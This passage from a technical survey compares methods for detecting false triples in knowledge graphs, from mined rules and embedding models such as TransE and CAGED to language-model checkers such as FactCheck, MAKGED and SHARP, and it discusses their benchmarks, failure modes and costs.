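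Melo and Paulheim also ran the system on DBpedia and NELL without adding errors, and judged the 100 most suspicious triples from each run by hand. On DBpedia, 89 were wrong with 10 inputs per relation and 80 with 25. On NELL, 45 were wrong with 10 inputs and 86 with 25. Most of the other 55 NELL triples in the 10-input run were true but had a head or tail with no recorded type. About 20% of NELL's entities had no recorded type, compared with 1% of DBpedia's.

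The errors included (Alan Ricard, formerTeam, Buffalo Bill), where the Wild West showman had replaced the Buffalo Bills football team. One of the true triples was that the Alan Turing Institute is located in the British Library. The institute was the only organization in DBpedia located in a library.

These are good results for the top of a list, but checking 100 triples out of millions doesn't measure recall. The results are also mainly evidence about types. With 10 inputs per relation, types made up 94% of the inputs the system chose on DBpedia and 97% on NELL. The manual check is therefore weak evidence that paths can find a false triple of the right type in a large, messy graph.

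### What counts as an anomaly

Another detector, SEKA, needs no false examples. For each triple, it lists the other paths of up to two relations between the head and tail. A one-class support vector machine, a model that learns the boundary of the normal cases, then picks out triples with unusual combinations of paths. *Anomaly Detection and Classification in Knowledge Graphs* (Senaratne, Christen and colleagues, 2024) presents SEKA and a taxonomy of anomalies called TAXO.

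TAXO separates triples that misuse a relation, such as one that gives a film a location, from triples that state a wrong relationship between two entities. Senaratne and colleagues state that, without outside evidence, a detector can find a triple of the second kind only if that triple makes another one anomalous. Their example from YAGO is (Marla Maples, hasChild, Donald Trump). A mother can have a child of that name, so the triple looks ordinary until one reads it alongside (Donald Trump, marriedTo, Marla Maples).

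They also tried to write a detection rule for each type of anomaly. They wrote none for false links between entities, because recognizing a false link that causes no other irregularity takes an expert or an outside source.

By this standard, candidate B is detectable only because the graph holds other facts about *Titanic*. The same kind of false triple about a little-known film with no recorded writer or other director would not conflict with anything in the graph.

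The manual check of SEKA also shows that unusual findings are often not false. Of its 100 most anomalous findings in YAGO, Senaratne and colleagues classed five as incorrect links between entities and nine as contradictions. In a graph of scientific datasets, none of the top 100 was either: 61 were entities with very few facts, 12 were entities with unusually many, and 27 were duplicates. A filter that deleted all 100 would have removed duplicates and penalized entities with few facts, but it would not have removed any known false facts.

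### Which side of a contradiction is false?

The conflict between the triples about Maples and Trump, like the one between two directors of *Titanic*, does not show which triple is false. Senaratne and colleagues note that some or all of the triples in a contradiction may be wrong. The Maples and Trump triples might even both be true, if the names refer to three or four different people. Deleting either one would then lose a fact and leave the different people mixed up.

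NELL kept the earlier claim, but a filter can instead compare the support for each side, for example by counting the other paths that connect *Titanic* to Cameron and to Scorsese. This works when the graph contains a lot of information about the true fact, but it can fail when the graph covers the two sides unevenly.

Melo and Paulheim describe such a case with rivers. DBpedia has one relation for the countries a river flows through and another for the country where it meets the sea. The country at the mouth should nearly always be on the list of countries the river flows through, so the classifier for the mouth relies heavily on that list. If the list is wrong, the true triple about the mouth can look more suspicious than the false triple in the list. If the list is missing, the true triple also looks wrong, and deleting it leaves the graph even less complete.

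A third fact is often a better way to decide between two conflicting triples. Maples was born in 1963 and Trump in 1946, so she cannot be his mother. But this works only if the graph contains the third fact and the software can use it. Galárraga and colleagues removed all numbers and strings from their graphs before mining, so they could not learn any rules about dates. When no such fact exists, a cautious filter can hold back both triples until a person or an outside source resolves the conflict, though this leaves some questions unanswered.

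### Where rules have nothing to work with

Rules and paths need facts around the triple being checked, and many entities have few. Niu and colleagues cite estimates that 75% of the people in Freebase, a large graph that Google once ran, lack a nationality and that 60% of those in DBpedia lack a birthplace. For a person without a birthplace, the citizenship rule makes no prediction, so it cannot catch a false citizenship. Longer rules do not help much, since each extra condition is another fact that may be missing. In Melo and Paulheim's tests, paths longer than two relations never improved the results.

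Repeated errors in the graph also affect learned rules, as they do learned type expectations. Such an error can become a rule or lower the confidence of a good one. If the software that swapped Cameron and Scorsese in the directing credits had also swapped them in the writing credits, the rule that writers often direct would not flag the error in *Titanic*'s credits.

Language models can suggest rules that do not depend entirely on the graph. In *ChatRule* (2023), a language model proposes logical rules, and the system ranks them by measures that include support and PCA confidence. The model might suggest a sensible rule about films even where the graph holds few examples of it, but ranking by support and confidence favors rules that the graph already satisfies. A rule that contradicted a widespread error would score badly because many facts in the graph would violate it, although those violations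 could reveal the error. ChatRule is designed to infer missing facts. Niu and colleagues (2025) list error detection among the tasks that language models could improve, but the systems they describe in that discussion use the models to infer new facts.

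## How do embedding models score whether a triple is plausible?

A mined rule that infers citizenship from birthplace makes no prediction for a person whose birthplace is missing. An embedding model can still score a triple about that person's citizenship, because it gives a number to any triple whose head, relation and tail appear somewhere in the graph. It represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers, called a *vector* or *embedding*.

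### Distances in TransE

Many of these models build on TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013). TransE treats a relation as a step from the head to the tail. If a triple is true, the head's vector plus the relation's vector should be close to the tail's vector. The score is the distance between that sum and the tail's vector, so a smaller distance means a more plausible triple.

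Suppose each vector has only two numbers. *Titanic* is at (1, 0) and directedBy is (0, 1), so the director of *Titanic* should be near (1, 1).

| Candidate director | Vector | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| James Cameron | (1, 1.1) | 0.1 |
| Martin Scorsese | (1.2, 1.3) | 0.36 |
| Paris | (4, −2) | 4.24 |

A threshold of 1 removes candidate A, (Titanic, directedBy, Paris), and keeps candidate B, (Titanic, directedBy, Martin Scorsese). Training tends to place Scorsese's vector near Cameron's because both have to fit many triples that link films to their directors. The vector for Paris has to fit triples about rivers, museums and France.

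A threshold of 0.2 would also remove Scorsese, but in a real graph it would remove many true triples. Each entity has a single vector for all its facts, so the vector usually can't fit them all exactly. For example, Joel and Ethan Coen should both be near the point for the director of *No Country for Old Men*, although each has also directed films without the other.

Real models use more numbers per vector than the example. Bordes and colleagues used 50 for FB15k, a test graph of 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations taken from Freebase. They also scaled every entity vector to length 1, which the example does not do. Without this limit, the model could meet its training objective just by making these vectors longer.

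### Training against made-up negatives

The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them to shorten the distances of the stored triples. This is not enough on its own, because the model could reduce every distance to zero by giving all entities the same vector and all relations the vector (0, 0). It also needs false triples to push away. The graph stores none, so TransE makes a random corruption of each stored triple and computes

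loss = max(0, γ + d(stored triple) − d(corrupted triple))

where d is the distance and γ is a margin, set to 1 for FB15k. The loss is zero once the corrupted triple is at least 1 farther away than the stored one. If the stored triple is Cameron's and the corruption is Paris, 1 + 0.1 − 4.24 is negative, so the loss is zero and nothing changes. If the corruption is Scorsese, the loss is 1 + 0.1 − 0.36 = 0.74, and the training step moves the vectors to bring Cameron closer and push Scorsese away.

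*Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (2022) explains that random replacement works because almost all possible triples are false. FB15k allows about 300 billion combinations of head, relation and tail, and stores 592,213 of them. Some corruptions are still true by chance, as when *Avatar* replaces *Titanic* in the triple naming Cameron as director. *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes one way to reduce these errors, replacing the tail more often in relations like directedBy, where many heads share a tail.

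For error detection, the bigger problem is that a random replacement is rarely as plausible as candidate B. If 300 of the 14,951 entities were film directors, only about one tail replacement in 50 would be a director. The other 49 would train the model to separate directors from cities, songs and universities, which a type constraint can already do.

*Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (2024) reviews ways to choose harder negatives, such as picking false triples whose vectors are close to those of a true one. But the closer a made-up triple is to a true one, the more likely it is to be a true fact that the graph is missing. Explicit negative statements, where they exist, avoid this risk. In an experiment on Wikidata, *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* (2025) found that training with them put more entities of the correct type among the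 top predictions. That helps filter out Paris, which has the wrong type, but not Scorsese, who has the correct one.

### Turning a distance into a decision

Bordes and colleagues built TransE for link prediction. To test it, they removed the head or tail of a true triple and ranked every entity as a replacement. On FB15k, the correct entity was in the top ten 47% of the time. This test depends only on the order of the candidates for one question, but an error detector has to decide whether to keep each triple. A distance of 0.5 may be short for one relation and long for another.

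Xie, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Does William Shakespeare REALLY Write Hamlet?*, therefore fit a separate threshold for each relation, choosing the value that best separates true triples from made-up ones in a validation set. Jia, Xiang and Chen (2018), in *Triple Trustworthiness Measurement for Knowledge Graph*, go further and convert the distance into a number between 0 and 1:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(δ − d)))

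Here δ is the threshold for the relation, and λ controls how sharply P falls as the distance passes δ. With δ = 1 and λ = 1, Cameron gets 0.71, Scorsese 0.65 and Paris 0.04. With λ = 5, Cameron gets 0.99 and Scorsese 0.96. Only λ changed, not the distances, so neither 65% nor 96% can be taken as the chance that Scorsese directed *Titanic*. *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (2019) calls a model calibrated only if its scores match true probabilities, so that about 65% of the triples scored 0.65 are true. Checking this requires a set of triples that someone has verified as true or false, which a graph does not normally include.

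### Learning from the graph that needs cleaning

Link prediction scores triples that are missing from the training data, whereas error detection usually scores triples that are already in the graph and that training treats as true. False triples therefore help shape the vectors that the detector later uses to judge them.

If candidate B is in the graph when training starts, training has to find a position for *Titanic* from which directedBy leads to both Cameron and Scorsese. If it moves *Titanic* from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.2), the predicted point becomes (1.1, 1.2). Cameron's distance from the predicted point rises from 0.1 to 0.14 and Scorsese's falls from 0.36 to 0.14, so the scores no longer favor the right director.

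For a famous film, other triples about its cast, writer and producer limit how far training can move its vector. An obscure film may have few such triples. If its only stored fact is a false claim that Scorsese directed it, training can put the film's vector at (1.2, 0.3), which gives the false triple a distance of zero, the best possible score.

To measure the damage, Xie and colleagues made false triples by swapping in entities that already occur with the same relation, then added them to FB15k. Without these errors, their version of TransE, which did better than the original, ranked the correct entity in the top ten 64.7% of the time. That figure fell to 59.8%, 56.3% and 51.8% when the added false triples equaled 10%, 20% and 40% of the true ones.

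A model that is better at judging new triples can be worse at finding errors in its training data. PTransE extends TransE with paths of several relations. When Jia and colleagues tested both models on triples not seen in training, PTransE classified 94.1% correctly and TransE 86.8%. But when Xie and colleagues used them to find false triples in the training data, PTransE did much worse than TransE. The two papers used different setups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good link prediction score is a poor guide to choosing an error detector.

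Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising*. They trained six existing models on NELL-995, a sample of about 154,000 triples from NELL, and counted how many of the stored triples each model rejected. Five of the six, including two designed for noisy graphs, rejected fewer than two triples on average. The sixth rejected about 1,200, but the number varied widely between runs. NELL-995 contains more than two errors. For example, one triple has News Corporation controlling a city called Murdoch, apparently because the extraction software mistook the businessman Rupert Murdoch for a place. The five models had fitted the graph so closely that they accepted nearly everything in it.

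### CKRL: a confidence for each triple

Xie and colleagues' remedy, CKRL, reduces the influence of doubtful triples on the vectors. It gives each triple a confidence C and trains the model to minimize

E = Σ d(h + r, t) × C(h, r, t)

over all stored triples, again with corrupted triples to push away. A triple with a confidence near zero adds little to the sum, so the model gains little by moving vectors to fit it.

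Every triple starts with a confidence of 1. During training, the software checks whether the triple's distance is smaller than that of a corrupted version by the margin. If it isn't, the software multiplies the confidence by 0.9. If it is, the software adds 0.0001, up to a maximum of 1. A triple that fails its first check therefore needs 1,000 successes to return to a confidence of 1.

Candidate A will probably fail often, since many random entities are closer to (1, 1) than Paris is. Ten failures in a row would lower its confidence to 0.35. Candidate B has a distance of 0.36, so it beats any corruption with a distance above 1.36. Most random entities are farther away than that, so candidate B keeps nearly full confidence.

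CKRL also uses paths of up to two relations between the head and tail. A triple's confidence rises if those paths often accompany its relation elsewhere in the graph, or if the vectors of the relations along the path add up to nearly the relation's own vector. This can help identify candidate B as false if several paths lead from *Titanic* to Cameron and none to Scorsese. Giving paths more weight improved link prediction but made error detection worse.

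To find errors, Xie and colleagues ranked the triples by distance rather than directly by confidence. When the list had caught 10% of the false triples, precision was between 84% and 94%, depending on how many false triples they had added. In the graph with the most errors, CKRL raised the top-ten rate from 51.8% to 56.9%, recovering about 40% of the drop caused by the added errors.

### KGTtm: three kinds of evidence

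KGTtm, the system of Jia and colleagues, does not rely on distance alone. It combines three scores:

trust(h, r, t) = N[RR(h, t), P(h, r, t), RP(h, r, t)]

RR measures how strongly the head and tail are connected, regardless of the relation. The software places one unit of resource on *Titanic*, lets it flow along the graph's links, and measures how much reaches Scorsese. P is the converted TransE distance. RP comes from a neural network that takes as input the three paths between head and tail that are closest in meaning to the triple. N is another small neural network, trained to output 1 for stored triples and 0 for false ones, which are made mostly by swapping in entities that already occur with the same relation.

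In a test with equal numbers of true and false triples, KGTtm classified 97.7% correctly by combining three scores, while each of its three scores alone reached between 81.1% and 88.1%. But Jia and colleagues built the network of links from all the stored triples, including those reserved for testing. If the software did not hide the link it was scoring, each true test triple had a direct link between its head and tail that most of the false ones lacked, and the 97.7% result is too high.

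A similar problem arises in a real graph, where the false triple is itself a link. Candidate B connects *Titanic* to Scorsese, so some of the resource flows along it and strengthens the evidence that the film and the director are related. Software that uses this method as a filter should remove each triple from the graph while scoring it.

### CAGED: two views of the same triple

CAGED (Zhang et al., 2022) compares triples with one another. It turns each triple into a node and builds two graphs of these nodes. One graph links a triple to others that involve its head, and the other links it to those that involve its tail. For candidate B, the first graph provides facts about *Titanic*, and the second provides facts about Scorsese, such as the other films he directed.

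A neural network computes a vector for the triple from each view, called x and z. Training has two objectives. One is the TransE loss, still with random replacements. The other, a *contrastive loss*, pulls x and z together if they come from the same triple and pushes them apart if they come from different ones. The confidence in a triple is then

C = σ(sim(x, z) − λ × d(h + r, t))

where sim measures how similar the two vectors are, λ sets the weight of the TransE distance, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A triple gets a low score if the two views disagree or the distance is long.

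To limit the influence of false triples, the network ignores neighboring triples that seem unrelated to the one it is processing. This assumes that false triples are less related to their neighbors than true ones. But a triple that credits a film to the wrong director may still have neighbors that are mostly about films and directors, so the network may not ignore it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on NELL-995 after making 5% of the triples false. The table shows each method's precision when it flagged the most suspicious 1% and 5% of the graph.

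| Method | Precision, top 1% | Precision, top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 66% | 38% |
| CKRL | 74% | 45% |
| KGTtm | 81% | 48% |
| CAGED | 85% | 52% |

Each method improved on the one before, but even the best, CAGED, missed about half of the false triples. It flagged 5% of a graph in which 5% was false, so its precision equaled its recall, and about half of the roughly 7,700 triples it flagged were not among the added errors. Some of these may have been NELL's own mistakes, which the test counts as true.

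CAGED performed better with both objectives than with either alone. Its precision in the top 5% was 38% with only the TransE loss, the same as TransE's, and 44% with only the contrastive loss.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, and newer detectors also use information beyond the links. *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption* (2023) reported that detectors based on graph structure struggle to separate errors from similar true triples. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025), by Zhang, the lead author of the CAGED paper, describes a successor that also uses entity attributes, which can help when important links are missing.

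Sun and colleagues' model selects a small set of triples and tries to rebuild the rest of the graph from them, using the entities' types instead of their identities. It flags the stored triples it can't rebuild. On NELL-995 it flagged about 25, including the one about News Corporation and Murdoch. However, in a list of 26 flagged triples, Sun and colleagues classed 16 as not being errors, and they acknowledge that the method has trouble telling isolated facts from errors. It also looks only for triples whose types differ from the usual pattern, so candidate B is outside its scope.

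Other work tries to make the vectors less fragile. In *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that small random changes to entity vectors made link prediction much worse. They then trained models to recover from such changes. This may keep predictions stable in a noisy graph, but it doesn't identify the false triples, and a false triple that the model has fitted well is not the kind of random change this training addresses.

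Other systems use the text of entity and relation names. *SASA* (2026) trains a text-based model to distinguish candidates with similar wording. *SERAG* (Moncla, Salazar and colleagues, November 2026) combines text with graph structure by averaging two scores. One comes from text embeddings of the triple's three names. The other is a TransE-style distance, computed after updating each entity's vector with information from its neighbors.

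Moncla and colleagues tested SERAG on a month of political events extracted from news, with 34,064 distinct triples. They had GPT-4.1 write deliberately implausible false events, using only entities and relations from the same day's real events, and made these 10% of the data. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision as it flags more and more triples. Random guessing scores 0.10. SERAG scored 0.321, and the best of three older detectors, which the researchers had adapted to the data, scored 0.159. At the chosen threshold, SERAG caught 45% of the false events, and 31% of the events it flagged were false.

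When Moncla and colleagues trained SERAG on earlier events and tested it on later ones, its score fell to 0.258. The text part alone reached 0.252, so the graph added almost nothing. Conditions were favorable for both results, because SERAG trained on labeled false events from the same generator and computed the entity vectors from a graph with no false events. Moncla and colleagues note that such a clean graph may not exist in practice. However, nobody checked the data by hand, so some generated events may have been true and some extracted ones false.

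### Resemblance to stored facts

A plausibility score measures how closely a triple resembles the facts already in the graph, or the text that a language encoder was trained on. Jia and colleagues justify their use of paths with the principle that "only a true triple can achieve popular recognition" from the other triples. This assumption is often reasonable because true facts tend to fit together, but a false triple can fit just as well if it repeats a common pattern.

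An embedding model could easily give a good score to the false triple (Australia, capital, Sydney), because Sydney is a large city with many links to Australia and capitals are often their countries' largest cities. Canberra, the actual capital, is smaller and likely has fewer links. If the graph already stores Canberra as the capital, training on that triple will move Canberra's vector to the right place, but Sydney's score may still pass the threshold.

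Conversely, a true but unusual fact can score as implausible. The actor Charles Laughton directed one film, *The Night of the Hunter*. If a graph otherwise describes him only as an actor, his vector will be near those of other actors, and the triple crediting him as the director may look like an error. Training on the triple will reduce its distance, but training on a false triple would do the same. Moncla and colleagues warn that "low model plausibility is not evidence that an event is false."

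A low score is therefore a reason to recheck a triple, but it is only a number and doesn't show what might be wrong, unlike a validator's report, which identifies the failed condition. Niu and colleagues attribute this poor explainability to replacing the graph's symbols with vectors.

A high score offers even less protection against planted facts, because an attacker can train a similar model on a public graph and choose a false triple that this model scores highly.

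## Can a language model check triples before they are retrieved?

An embedding model gives candidate B, (Titanic, directedBy, Martin Scorsese), a good score because Scorsese directs films. A language model can reject the triple because its training text contained a lot about *Titanic*. This evidence comes from outside the graph, so tampering with the graph does not change it.

Researchers have set up this check in several ways:

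- The model judges the triple from memory.
- The system looks up documents about the triple and gives them to the model.
- The system gives the model the neighboring triples from the graph.
- Several models judge the same triple and vote.
- An agent, meaning a model that uses tools over several steps, plans its own checks.

### Judging from memory

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) tested how well language models check about 13,500 triples from memory, with documents and by voting. Their benchmark, FactCheck, has three parts. In one, FactBench, the false triples are altered versions of true ones that still respect domain and range constraints. The other two are samples from DBpedia and YAGO that people labeled by hand, so their false triples are the graphs' own errors.

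The table shows five models' F1 scores for identifying the false triples. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is high only when both are high. The coin-flip column gives the score for flagging half of the triples at random.

| Collection | Triples | Share false | Coin flip | From memory | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 2,800 | 46% | 0.48 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.80–0.90 |
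| DBpedia | 9,344 | 15% | 0.23 | 0.20–0.37 | 0.33–0.39 |
| YAGO | 1,386 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |

The models did well on FactBench, only somewhat better than chance on DBpedia, and no better than chance on YAGO. On YAGO with documents, Gemma2, a model with 9 billion parameters, scored 0.92 on true triples and 0.03 on false ones, which means it caught roughly three of the 14 or so errors and flagged about 190 true triples as false.

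The five models are small and none is newer than 2024, so current ones would know more. But a larger model can also get obscure facts wrong. In *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*, Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-Max, a much larger model from Alibaba, on triples from a part of Wikidata with many little-known entities, half of them false triples. Relying only on its memory, the model caught about 96% of the false triples but also rejected 47% of the true ones. It seems to have treated unfamiliar facts as false.

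A knowledge graph is useful in large part because it holds facts that a language model wasn't trained on. If an office changes hands after a model's training ends, its training data names the previous holder, and it may flag the correct triple as an error. A public model's training data also doesn't include who leads a company's internal project, so the model cannot tell the right name from a planted one. Checking triples against a model's memory therefore works best for well-known facts, such as the director of *Titanic*, which the model could often supply correctly without the graph.

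### Looking the fact up

Retrieved documents can fill these gaps. In FactCheck, a language model rewrites the triple as a sentence and generates up to ten questions about it. The system searches Google with the sentence and the three most relevant questions, collects up to 100 pages per search, and keeps the ten documents closest to the sentence. The model then judges the triple using passages from those documents.

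Retrieved documents helped a lot on FactBench but little on DBpedia. Shami and colleagues suggest that DBpedia's variety may be the reason. The DBpedia sample uses 1,092 relations and FactBench only ten, and an unusual relation is harder to turn into a good search. Documents also made some models worse at recognizing true triples. Gemma2's F1 score on the true DBpedia triples fell from 0.85 to 0.79.

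A single search can fail because documents rarely word a fact the way a triple does. In *AgentKGV*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes a query, reads the results, and rewrites the query until it has enough evidence or reaches eight turns. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a larger model's successful searches, then trained it further with a reward for correct verdicts and a small penalty for every search after the first.

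The main test used T-REx, a collection that links Wikidata triples to Wikipedia text. To make hard false triples, Heo and colleagues replaced each tail with the most similar tail that occurs with the same relation. On relations that were rare in training, the average of the F1 scores for true and false triples was 0.656 when the model answered from memory, 0.777 with one search and 0.871 for the trained agent. The agent averaged 1.63 searches per triple and scored 0.863 on relations that were absent from training.

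A second test used a company's Korean graph, which software had built automatically. Human annotators found 337 of the sampled triples true and 114 wrong, and the wrong ones were real errors from faulty extraction and noisy sources. The published scores correspond to these counts:

| Method | Wrong triples caught (of 114) | True triples flagged (of 337) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 67 | 176 | 28% |
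| One search | 89 | 249 | 26% |
| Agent after the first training stage | 62 | 106 | 37% |
| Agent after both stages | 50 | 73 | 41% |

Since 25% of the triples were wrong, flagging at random would have given a precision of 25%. Relying on the model's memory or a single search was barely more precise. The single search flagged nearly three quarters of the true triples, probably because the model often rejected a triple when the search found nothing useful. The fully trained agent was the most precise but missed more than half of the errors, and its second training stage reduced the number of errors it caught from 62 to 50.

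These figures are rough because the test had only 114 wrong triples, and Heo and colleagues describe it as a sanity check. It is still the most relevant test here for anyone with a private graph, because it combines real errors with facts that a public model is unlikely to know. The large drop from T-REx also fits a wider pattern, in which detectors do better on made-up errors than on real ones.

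### Reading the neighboring triples

A checker can also read the rest of the graph. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives*, present MAKGED, which uses four copies of the language model Llama 2. Each copy sees a different part of the triple's surroundings:

- links that leave the head
- links that arrive at the head
- links that leave the tail
- links that arrive at the tail

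A graph neural network converts each set of links into vectors, which the system combines with Llama 2's representation of the triple. Fine-tuning then trains each of the four copies of Llama 2 to judge triples using its own part of the graph. If their judgments differ, the copies discuss the triple for up to three rounds and vote, and a separate summarizer breaks ties.

In an example from a China Mobile graph, four agents discussed whether the Huawei Honor 10 phone supports 5G. Two initially said yes. The other two pointed out that the phone came out in 2018 and has a processor without 5G, and by the third round all four agreed that the triple was false. Llama 2 on its own had accepted the triple.

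Li and colleagues made about 30% of the triples in two test graphs false by replacing entities and relations with similar ones. MAKGED classified 77.5% of the triples correctly on FB15K and 82.8% on WN18RR, a graph of English word meanings. A checker that accepted everything would score about 70%, so the gain is modest for a method that uses four models and a discussion between them. KG-BERT, a much older text model, did nearly as well, with 76.8% and 81.6%.

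MAKGED's accuracy depended on giving its four agents different evidence. When all four saw the same set of links, accuracy on FB15K fell to between 69% and 72%. Without discussion it was 73%. But all of this evidence comes from inside the graph, so MAKGED has little evidence about entities with few links, and it can misjudge a false triple if several of the neighboring triples are also false.

### An agent that plans its checks

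SHARP, the system of Ma and colleagues, combines the graph with outside evidence. Given a triple, it finds the three most similar cases in a bank of 200 worked examples. It then uses those cases and the graph's schema to write a plan, such as checking what the two entities are, looking at their links and searching the web for a date. It has five tools:

- definitions of entities and relations
- neighboring triples
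- paths of up to three relations between head and tail
- Wikipedia
- web search

After each step it reads the result and decides what to do next. It has at most ten turns before it must give a verdict.

Ma and colleagues tested SHARP on FB15K-237, a version of FB15K without inverse relations, and on the sample of little-known Wikidata entities. Each test set had 500 true triples and 500 false ones. They made the false triples by replacing an entity with another of the same type and checked by hand that the results were not accidentally true.

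| Method | FB15K-237 | Wikidata sample |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three embedding models | 66.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Max from memory | 76.6% | 74.5% |
| SHARP, using Qwen3-Max | 87.1% | 93.6% |

The embedding models did no better than chance on the Wikidata sample because none of its entities had appeared in training. SHARP caught about 98% of the false triples on that sample and rejected 11% of the true ones. On FB15K-237 it caught about 92% of the false triples and rejected 17% of the true ones.

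Access to evidence explains only part of the improvement. A simpler system that read the same sources in one pass did worse on both graphs with each of three language models. SHARP's accuracy on the two graphs fell to 77.9% and 79.1% without the planning step, and to 75.7% and 80.5% without Wikipedia and web search.

Some of the false triples were easier to detect than "same type" suggests. One listed a genus of plants as the parent taxon of Kemp's thicket rat. Both are taxa, so the triple would pass a type check, but knowing that a rat is not a plant is enough to reject it.

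Some of SHARP's apparent mistakes may also be correct. It rejected a triple that put the football player Dat Nguyen on the Texas A&M team of the 1930s because he was born in 1975, but the benchmark labels that triple true.

Ma and colleagues also read the evidence behind 100 correct verdicts and judged it sufficient in 85. On FB15K-237 the agent averaged 9.8 interactions per triple, so many checks there probably ended at the turn limit, where the system must choose even if the evidence is inconclusive. Ma and colleagues recommend SHARP for selective or human-supervised checking, and say that a triple with conflicting evidence should go to a human curator instead of triggering an automatic change to the graph.

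### Votes among similar models

Voting helps if the models make different mistakes. If four models each wrongly accept a false triple 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least three of them accept it together less than 3% of the time. If their mistakes coincide because they learned the same wrong facts from the same web pages, they accept it together 20% of the time, which is no better than using one model.

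Shami and colleagues had four open models vote and used a fifth to break ties. The vote was steadier than a typical single model but did not consistently beat the best one. On FactBench with documents, the vote scored 0.89 on false triples, the same as Gemma2 alone. When they grouped the triples by which models judged them correctly, the largest group was generally the one all four got right. Shami and colleagues conclude that the models share much of their knowledge and many of their errors.

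The models agreed more when given documents, with ties falling from 14–26% of votes to 6–9%. Some of this is real improvement, but the models were also reading the same pages. If a page is wrong, four models that believe it count as one piece of evidence. Voters with different sources, as in MAKGED, seem more useful than more models with the same sources.

### Well formed, or supported by its source?

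People often use a language model to check a graph that software has extracted from text. The model can judge whether each triple makes sense under the schema and whether the source text supports it. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) scores these separately for diabetes graphs extracted from medical abstracts. *ValidityScore* is the share of triples that a judge model considers well formed, and *FActScore\** is the share that it considers supported by the source text.

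A triple can pass one test and fail the other. The triple (beta-receptor, part_of, plasma membrane) is true and well formed. Belova and colleagues count (beta-receptor, part_of, human) as invalid, though it is arguably true, because the whole should be a specific structure. A triple can also be well formed with nothing in the text to support it.

The GraphMERT paper's small extraction model, also called GraphMERT, scored 69.8% on support and 68.7% on validity. The graph that Qwen3-32B extracted from the same abstracts scored 40.2% and 43.0%, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Qwen3-32B thus rejected more than half of its own triples when asked about them one at a time. One of these was (diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area), where "finding site" should mean a part of the body.

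The two scores can also move in opposite directions. GraphMERT learns from a starting graph, which Belova and colleagues took from the UMLS, a curated collection of medical vocabularies. When they used the graph from Qwen3-32B instead, support rose to 74.4% and validity fell to 58.0%. The scores partly overlap, though, because the prompt for the support score also covers whether the triple is logically sound.

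Both scores depend heavily on the judge. Qwen3-32B judged 31% of the triples in its own graph invalid, while Gemini 2.0 rejected only 0.3% of them. Qwen3-32B also rejected 35% of the triples from the UMLS, which experts maintain, and Gemini rejected 1%. Used as a filter, Qwen3-32B would have removed about a third of a curated graph, while Gemini would have removed almost nothing from either graph.

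Neither check tests whether the triple is true. If a web page falsely states that Scorsese directed *Titanic* and software extracts candidate B from it, the triple passes both.

*From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model checks a new triple against its source text, then compares it with triples from earlier documents. The model labels the triple consistent, contradictory, a refinement or redundant, and recommends adding, updating, merging or rejecting it. This comparison can expose candidate B if the graph already lists Cameron, but if the model recommends updating, the false triple could replace the true one.

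### When the evidence repeats the falsehood

Checking a triple against documents works best when the documents are independent of the triple. If software misread a sentence and produced a false triple, other pages are unlikely to contain the same mistake, so a search will often expose it. The documents are not independent if the search returns the page that the triple came from.

To avoid checking a triple against its own source, Shami and colleagues discard pages from the graph's sources. When checking a DBpedia triple, for example, they drop Wikipedia pages, because DBpedia comes from Wikipedia. But other websites copy Wikipedia, and this filter can miss copies that repeat the same error.

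SHARP has a narrower safeguard, in which its graph tools hide the triple under test, its inverse and any equivalent statement, so the agent can't confirm a triple by finding it in the graph. The agent can still use Wikipedia and public web pages, which Ma and colleagues regard as legitimate evidence. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but they also note that the agent's record of its evidence doesn't guarantee that the sources are correct.

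An attacker who plants a false fact may also control the evidence used to check it. A false page about *Titanic* would compete with thousands of accurate ones, which the checker would probably find. A little-known film may have only a few pages, including the one that introduced the false triple. The checker would then find a document that supports the triple and none that contradicts it. The model's memory is also weakest for such films.

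None of these studies tested triples for which someone had also planted supporting documents, so their results are weak evidence about this kind of attack. For example, SHARP's 93.6% on little-known entities measures how well it detects false triples that nobody had tried to support. Requiring two sources would help only if they were independent, and checking that requires a record of where each one got its information.

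### The cost of ten million checks

The table multiplies the reported figures for one check by ten million, the number of triples in a fairly large private graph. The times assume each study's hardware and level of parallelism, and adding machines would shorten them.

| Check | Reported for one triple | Ten million triples |
|---|---|---|
| Shami and colleagues, from memory | 0.2–0.4 seconds | 3–6 weeks |
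| Shami and colleagues, reading documents already collected | 1.6–2.9 seconds | 6–11 months |
| Shami and colleagues, collecting the documents | About 6 minutes | About 115 years |
| Li and colleagues, discussion among agents | 2.3 seconds per round, 1.8 rounds | Up to 16 months |
| Ma and colleagues, 50 checks at once | 1.3–1.9 seconds, $0.006–0.011 | 5–7 months, $60,000–110,000 |
| Heo and colleagues, T-REx | 1.63 searches | 16 million searches |

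The 115-year estimate assumes collecting pages for one triple at a time. Most of that time is spent waiting for websites to respond, so 1,000 parallel collectors would finish in about six weeks. The system fetched about 155 documents per triple and used only ten, so fetching fewer would reduce the work.

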